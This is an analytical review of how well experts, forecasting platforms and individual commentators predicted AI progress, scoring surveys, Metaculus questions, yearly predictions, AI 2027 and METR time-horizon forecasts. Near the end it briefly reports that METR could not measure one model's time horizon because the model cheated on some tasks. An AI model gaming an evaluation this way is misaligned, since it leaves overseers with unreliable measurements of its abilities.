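A harder baseline to beat is a forecast that gives every task the same probability. Giving all 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share that happened, also scores 0.21. Choosing 31% requires hindsight, but 28%, the researchers' own expected share (9 of 32), scores 0.22. So the researchers' opinions about which tasks would come first barely improved their score over a flat guess.

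The researchers knew something about the order. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. But they also made enough confident mistakes, which a flat guess avoids, to cancel most of the benefit of that knowledge.

### How much depends on the rulings

Levermore calls his rulings somewhat subjective. He was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 of the 32 tasks had happened, which is a wide range.

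One task was to write a high-school history essay that would get high marks and pass plagiarism detectors. Three months after ChatGPT's release, he ruled that AI couldn't do this. If he had ruled the other way, the Brier score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. If five more of the tasks with forecasts rounded to 10% had succeeded, it would have been 0.34, much worse than always forecasting 50%. If three fewer had succeeded, it would have been 0.14. The score could plausibly be anywhere in that range, so it is weak evidence that the researchers forecast well or badly.

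He also points out that labs may have done some tasks without telling anyone. That would make his count too low and, in most cases, the researchers' score too good.

### Too slow on text, too fast on games

The total is nearly perfect because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Grouping his 32 tasks, with probabilities read off straight lines as before, shows how large the errors were.

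| Type of task | Tasks | Expected to have happened | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions and code | 7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Other (translation, speech, images, music, mathematics and so on) | 15 | 3.4 | 4 |

The groups are small and others might draw them differently, but the first two rows are hard to explain as bad luck. In 2016, AI's most recent impressive results were in games. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, and the survey's notes on the Atari tasks cite recent work on programs that learned to play them. Researchers may have expected these successes to continue. Language models with general abilities did not exist yet, so researchers had no trend to extrapolate for them.

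By 2023, the survey had proved about right as a guide to AI in general, but it would have badly misled someone using it to choose between investing in robots and investing in software that writes.

The 10-year deadline passed in mid-2026, so we can now score the people who gave probabilities too. Their total of 13 tasks may prove too low. Levermore had already counted 10 by early 2023, and by December 2025 AI could arguably win the Putnam, which the same people had given a 5% chance of happening within 10 years. A full score would need new rulings on the other tasks.

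### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The surveys' best-known forecast is the year by which machines have even odds of outperforming humans at every task. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in October 2023.

Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among the people who named years and found that chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0001). The form of the question can't explain the change either, because the organisers used the same two forms in both years. Even the people who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

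The most obvious explanation is that the later respondents had seen systems that the earlier ones hadn't, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

But the 13-year shift probably did not come entirely from careful reassessment, because forecasts for nearer events moved much less. The year by which respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at everything went from 2029 to 2027. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them.

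The answers about distant events also seem unstable. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. It moved 28 years later over a period that included GPT-3 and AlphaFold2, then 48 years earlier after ChatGPT. Researchers had access to the papers throughout, and had written many of them. Perhaps most of them changed their minds when they used ChatGPT, as other people did. The surveys can't show whether this happened, because they compare two groups of respondents and don't track individuals' forecasts.

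### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a panel in June 2025 that could fix this problem. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They are asked five or six questions about once a month and are paid about $2,000 a year if they answer them all. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. In 2026 the institute repeated one of its first questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040, so it can begin to track how opinions change within one panel.

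The second survey asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by each of three dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

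On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median's Brier score if the answer is yes |
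|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 |

The paper's abstract gives the 60% figure for 2040, which looks good, but the other two figures look poor. The proof arrived 14 months after the survey closed. If the median expert's 10% is spread evenly over the time until the end of 2027, about 5 percentage points fall before the proof, so the result came at roughly the 5th percentile of the forecast. The most optimistic tenth of the experts did much better, giving at least 44.5% for 2027, which scores 0.31 or less.

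These scores assume that the question resolves as yes. Murphy and colleagues require a credible report from the Clay Institute of a solution. Since a person worked with the AI, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The prize cannot be awarded until at least two years after publication, and several respondents thought this made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, but the rules require only a report of a solution, not an award. If the report comes after 2027, the 10% forecast will score an excellent 0.01, even though the mathematics was finished more than a year before the deadline.

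### What the panel's members argued

Many of the people who gave high probabilities relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would have the result within 12 to 18 months. Reporters later identified it as the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. These forecasters were right to expect a solution soon, but they relied on a claim about a different problem at a different company. One respondent did name the Riemann hypothesis as especially suitable for work with AI, comparing it to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s with extensive computer checking.

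People who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. Many of them also thought the current kind of AI couldn't produce new concepts. One specialist wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Another quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

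That was a reasonable summary of what AI had publicly done by then. As with the MATH benchmark in 2021, the mistake was assuming that the limits of the systems of the time would last for years.

The result doesn't help much in comparing types of forecaster, because experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, as did computer science specialists and economists. Also, a single event happening is only weak evidence that a 10% forecast for it was wrong.

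The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, provide a second check. When the experts answered, the best score was 19%, and their median forecasts were 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. The 2025 forecast was sensible, since a model reached 29% that August. A separate set of forecasts for 2025 also did well over this short period. Its median was about right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

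The forecasts for later dates look much too slow. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The panel's question covered only Tiers 1 to 3, which are easier, so the model could presumably score well over 55% on them more than a year before the 2027 deadline. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more on those tiers by 2030.

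Some of the panel's other forecasts will be hard to check against events. Respondents predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The first version of the results reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But respondents who all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most panelists will choose something else. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

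A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), has stricter rules. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so his proof probably doesn't count.

### Was Metaculus "near chance" on AI?

In March 2023, an analysis of some of Metaculus's AI questions gave its community forecast a Brier score of 0.237, which seemed hardly better than chance. Metaculus replied by analyzing all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, which included 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community scored 0.207 on this larger set.

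Metaculus argues that a score of 0.207 is far from chance. On questions whose true probability q is between about 30% and 70%, even a perfect forecaster's average score, q(1 − q), is worse than that. Metaculus staff also simulated results as if each event had exactly the probability that the community gave it, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The actual result is therefore what one might expect from a well-calibrated crowd facing uncertain questions.

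This is good evidence that the forecasts weren't worthless, but it doesn't show that they were good. With only 64 questions, the score is also compatible with fairly poor calibration, and Metaculus doesn't claim otherwise. Always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat, as the 2016 survey showed. A 2021 analysis covered 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The community's forecasts implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. The community scored 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.196 it would have scored by saying 27% every time.

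The community did better on the 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It scored 0.096 on the averaged Brier score that Metaculus uses for these questions, compared with 0.172 for someone who spread their probability evenly over the allowed range. Luck is very unlikely to explain that gap. But some of the ranges were probably much wider than any informed person would have considered, which makes the even spread easy to beat.

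The community's 0.207 isn't comparable with the surveyed researchers' 0.21, and their similarity is a coincidence. The two groups answered different questions, and the researchers were forecasting five and a half years ahead, while many of the Metaculus questions lasted only months.

### The community and the weighted forecast

Metaculus's other forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, scored 0.182 on the 64 yes-or-no questions, somewhat better than the community forecast's 0.207. An older breakdown of Metaculus's AI record shows both forecasts at different times before the answers were known.

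| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

The table's rows cover different questions, because only those that stayed open for a year can have a one-year score. Questions that stay open longer also tend to be about less likely events, which are easier to score well on. On a quick reading, the community forecast looks useless a year ahead and the weighted forecast seems to get better the earlier it is made, but the second finding can't be true as a general rule.

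The samples are also tiny. If one event that the community thought 80% likely had had the opposite outcome, the community's average score over 13 questions would have changed by almost 0.05. The last row covers a single question. Across 334 questions on all subjects, the community scored 0.145 on forecasts made a year ahead, so AI seems to have been harder to forecast than the typical Metaculus subject.

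The weighted forecast did better in every row, but slightly worse on the number and date questions, with 0.103 against 0.096. In the comments on the analysis, a Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on the worst of these questions. The weighted version makes forecasts more extreme, which helps when the crowd is too cautious but hurts when it is overconfident. So the weighted figure is probably better for yes-or-no questions about AI, but the evidence doesn't support using it for dates.

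### Benchmarks again

Forecasts weren't especially accurate even in a tournament with prize money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the tournament, which had 111 questions on AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, using the weighted forecast when each question closed. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread over the possible answers. On a log score where higher is better and an even spread gets 0, the average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's number and date questions.

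Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of new AI papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall. The 2016 survey also had offsetting errors.

Prieto warns against concluding that AI was improving quickly while everything around it lagged behind. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends a lot on conference deadlines. The finding about benchmarks is more useful because it matches what happened on MATH and MMLU. A Metaculus average over all AI questions is therefore a poor measure of how well its users forecast AI capabilities.

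An earlier, smaller series had a more select group of forecasters, made up of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Their average log score on its 11 resolved number and date questions was 1.77, much better than the 0.70 in the later tournament. The two groups answered different questions, so the earlier group may have scored better because it was more skilled or better informed, or because its questions were easier.

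## How accurate are close readers over many forecasts?

Most people who follow AI papers never publish enough forecasts for anyone to score. Miles Brundage, who expected DeepMind to make big progress on Go, is an exception. In January 2017 he published a list of forecasts for the year, each with a probability, and a year later he scored them himself.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Several of the forecasts are about Atari video games, which researchers use to test programs that learn by trial and error. On the usual scale, random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. Researchers report a program's median or mean score over about 50 games. The penalty in the last column is the squared gap that goes into the Brier score.

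| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Happened? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A program matches an older one on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Over 120% on DeepMind's Labyrinth tasks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
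| No human beats a program like AlphaGo | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Something "really impressive" in transfer learning | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A top-three StarCraft program uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |

Brundage reports a Brier score of 0.22 over 12 forecasts, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. His score includes a forecast of which methods would bring the advance in transfer learning, though he had said he wouldn't count it. The 11 forecasts in the table average 0.21.

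He did best where he extended a trend. For the first three forecasts, he plotted the best Atari scores so far, continued the lines and judged the ranges by eye. The best median had been about 150% in 2016, so his forecast of 300% to 500% was bold, but a program called Ape-X reached 434%. His average penalty on these three forecasts was 0.12. The three successes are hardly independent, though, because the same result settled the first two, and a program with a high median usually has a high mean.

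Ape-X also used much more computing power than earlier programs, and, as with AlphaGo, a good part of the progress came from that increase. The best result with roughly the computing resources of 2016 was 223%, well below both ranges. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the scoring, thought all three forecasts would have failed at equal computing power. Brundage hadn't set that condition, so he counted them as correct.

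Brundage's failed forecasts had other origins. For speech recognition, which he didn't know well, he relied on an optimistic expert. He knew Atari research well, but he still set the trend aside and deferred to a few optimists about Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a lot of exploration. He based his forecast about transfer learning (using what a program has learned on one task to help with another) on how much researchers were talking about it in 2016. He later reflected that people often work on a problem because it is difficult and interesting, not because they are about to solve it.

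All four misses overestimated progress, though the StarCraft forecast came close, since a program that used deep learning finished fourth. Brundage didn't conclude that he should simply expect less progress, partly because some of his forecasts had no upper limit and so could fail only by being too optimistic. But he suspected that the people around him had influenced his forecasts, because he spent a lot of time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expected rapid progress.

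His score also depends on two easy forecasts. He calls the one about human-level AI a "freebie" and says the one about AlphaGo looks like another in retrospect. His average score on the other nine is 0.26, slightly worse than he would have got by always saying 50%.

Like Metaculus's score, his 0.22 can't be compared with the 0.21 of the researchers surveyed in 2016, because the questions were different. He wrote his own questions, which covered only the year ahead. If he had added ten forecasts as safe as the one about human-level AI to the 11 in the table, his score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.11, even if he knew nothing more about AI.

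### Eight years of yearly predictions

State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

The predictions have no probabilities, so a hit rate of 48% could be good or bad. The authors were very well calibrated if they thought each prediction was about 50% likely, but badly overconfident if they thought each was 80% likely. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is reasonable, but no better comparison is available because nobody else answered the same questions.

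The authors did better on research than on investment. Up to the 2024 edition, 9 of their 16 predictions about research were right and 2 were partly right, compared with 1 right and 1 partly right out of 4 about investment. Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Like Brundage, they were often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

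### What 421 followers of AI expected from 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to make forecasts for 2025. The 421 respondents were self-selected and not typical of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Nobody checked how many papers they read, but they are probably the largest group of people following AI closely to have answered the same forecasting questions.

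Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and OSWorld tests whether it can do simple tasks on a computer. The other two were Cybench, which tests hacking, and FrontierMath, which tests mathematics.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
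|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | no change given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change given | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which most of the scores rose a great deal. The median forecast was too low on four benchmarks and too high on one, and it missed by 20 points or more only on Cybench. Some respondents hadn't looked at the trend in Cybench scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because regulators might take an interest, but the companies published them.

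The respondents' ranges were good too. About a third of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Taking the five benchmarks together, about 81% of the ranges did. (They were all guessing at the same five results, so this is much weaker evidence than several hundred separate tests would be.)

### How o3 moved the starting line

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, while people were still filling in the survey. It raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered in the second week of December were therefore forecasting from a much lower starting point than those who answered in January.

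The FrontierMath median of 40% was very close to the result because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. If more people had answered early, the overall forecast would have been too low. The later group probably took o3 as the start of a steep climb. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake on a larger scale. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly pass 50% by December, and he now thinks he gave o3 too much weight.

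The new baseline was also less reliable than it looked. The 24% was OpenAI's measurement, but Epoch AI's measurements decided the result, and its highest score for o3 was 18.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents still reasoned from the old 55%, because AI Digest didn't update the reference figures until several weeks into the survey. That should have made the median forecast too low, but it was 7 points too high.

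Mathematicians had been much more cautious about FrontierMath. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, Terence Tao, one of the leading mathematicians it consulted, said he expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Within two months, o3 had solved about a quarter of them. Tao was not forecasting a score, though. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so AI could make a lot of progress before reaching the ones he would find hard. The benchmark also checks only the answer, which a model can sometimes guess from an informal argument. Still, the followers of AI who answered before o3 expected much more progress in one year than his remark suggests, and they were closer to the truth. Paul Christiano had similarly underestimated AI's progress on the Mathematical Olympiad.

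### Worse forecasts outside the benchmarks

The respondents did much worse at forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

AI Digest was partly responsible for the low revenue forecasts, because it gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, while revenue grew 4.8 times. Their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure, since tripling it gives only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

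Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26. Many respondents had argued, correctly as far as anyone knows, that models would not invent truly new threats, but they overlooked that a model could also meet the condition for a higher risk level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

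Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected later dates scored slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). So we can't use accuracy on next year's benchmarks to decide whose long-range forecast to believe.

### Ajeya Cotra's record

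Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years, came third in the AI Digest survey. She entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. With 421 entrants, placing third took some luck, and it evidently didn't require great accuracy.

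In the same post she made forecasts for 2026, including ten about tasks, grouped in five pairs. She thought AI had roughly an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she judged how the forecasts stood, with a lot of help from two AI models, and published the results in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Easier task (80%) | August 2026 | Harder task (20%) | August 2026 |
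|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Make a coherent 4-minute video | Close | Make a 10-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
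| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | Arguable |

The Olympiad result was decisive, because several AI systems scored a perfect 42 points. Whether AI can write a publishable mathematics paper by itself is harder to judge. By August it had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain the work well enough for such a paper. She thinks AI has beaten her forecast "in spirit".

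She concludes that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities look better than that suggests, because they imply that about five of the ten tasks would happen by the end of the year. If the birthday party and the video also succeed and the paper doesn't count, exactly the five easier tasks will have happened, and her Brier score will be an excellent 0.04. If those two fail and the paper counts, it will be 0.22. She chose tasks on both sides of what she thought possible, which is a harder test than choosing only tasks she expected to happen.

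Cotra's software forecast, which was about METR's time horizon, went wrong much sooner. On 5 March, seven weeks after publishing it, she called it "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Other groups have also predicted METR's time horizon.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and then become superintelligent. Its authors included many figures so that people could check it. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared those for 2025 with events. (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, work on the project.)

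| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimate that progress on the quantities they could measure went at about 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated this by averaging within each category, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They prefer the 65% figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities.

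The scenario predicted a 13-point rise on SWE-bench Verified from 72%, but the actual rise was 2.5 points. The AI Digest respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark. The two sets of forecasts aren't fully independent, since both come from much the same community and Kokotajlo's group helped to analyse the survey. The scenario was much more accurate than the respondents on revenue, but it was written about four months later.

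The grade for software abilities depends on which curve is used, because the originally published one contained an error. Progress in METR's time horizon was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central version of what the model actually implied. The first figure is the fairer test of the published forecast, since readers in April 2025 saw only the original curve. The second is a better test of the model behind it.

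When the authors repeated the exercise later in 2026, their estimate rose to between 70% and 90%. By then they had dropped some of the older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

One of the worst grades in February was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario predicted that AI would bring research to 1.9 times its normal speed by the end of 2026. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project explained that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The scenario's figure for late 2026 now looks much better. METR examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises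 METR's main finding: progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and probably mostly because of AI. He puts this several months ahead of the scenario.

The range includes a speed well below the scenario's. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, since METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. But within nine months, the same prediction went from being one of the scenario's clearest failures to possibly being ahead of schedule.

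### Forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", which they say will exist when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

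Some of the reasons were based on measurements. METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the faster recent trend, and the two men now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also changed what he thought an automated coder would need to do. He had assumed it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement is based on one model, so a less impressive release could reverse it.

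Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, and a survey repeated every year or two can't react as quickly. But a person who moves from one date to another and back has named several dates, and one of them may well turn out to be right. A fair score would have to average over all the versions, as Metaculus does with its own forecasts.

Other close readers also went from expecting too much to expecting too little. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. On that view, by August a model might have managed half of the software tasks that take a person 8 hours. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already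 much better at AI research than he had realised, and was also improving faster than he had realised.

### One question, several kinds of forecaster

METR's time horizon allows a fairly direct comparison, because close readers, surveyed experts, superforecasters and people extending the trend all made forecasts for the end of 2026. METR gives an AI many software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

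1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | January 2026 | just under 20 hours | |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours | |
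| Cotra | March 2026 | over 100 hours | |
| Expert panel, median | April–May 2026 | | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | April–May 2026 | | 3.5 hours |
| Public, median | April–May 2026 | | 3 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is for 50% reliability and the panel's 3.4 hours is for 80%, so the two may not disagree. In February METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and on 20 April the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, about an eighth as long. If that ratio is typical, the panel's 3.4 hours corresponds to roughly 27 hours at 50% reliability. That is close to what Cotra expected in January, but only about a quarter of what she had come to expect by March. The conversion is rough because the two measurements may come from different models and the ratio may change.

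### Which trend to extend

Cotra's January forecast was mostly an extrapolation. The longest 50% horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which gave just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress seemed to have sped up recently, though she wasn't sure, so she raised the figure to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

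A forecaster who trusted the recent data would have predicted a much longer time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 revision, estimates the newer growth rate at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A tenfold increase from Opus 4.5's horizon would be about 48 hours. Greenblatt had already calculated in August 2025 that the doubling time that year was about 135 days, down from 185 days in 2024. The forecast therefore depended mainly on how many years of data to use, and Cotra stayed close to the long-run average.

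The panel apparently did the same. A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate before it revised its tasks. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and the median expert said 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 hours takes only about one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians together imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026. Superforecasters said 2028, which made them more optimistic about the pace of progress than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. The public said 2037.

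### What METR measured

On 8 May, before the panel's survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians. All three were very probably too low, because the question was about the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, and more than seven months remained for a model to beat this result.

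Cotra's January forecast also looked too low. She abandoned it after Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, since ten more months of progress at that pace would almost certainly take the horizon past 24 hours. The estimate's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she also relied on the model's results on long tasks. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

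The size of the forecasts' errors is much harder to determine. METR reported on 26 June that it could not reliably measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours contains none of them, and her March guess of over 100 hours could be right or far too high.

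METR also had few long tasks left to test with, since only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer. Cotra had foreseen this in January and described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. In that sense, the result was within her range, near the top.

Even without cheating, the horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error in the analysis lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, which would turn 24 hours into about 10 or 55. The data are therefore far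 too imprecise to test Cotra's 24 hours against the trend's 20, but they can distinguish doubling every seven months from doubling every four.

A steady doubling may also be the wrong trend to extrapolate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it seemed. Forecasts that start from 5 hours are less affected, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people take.

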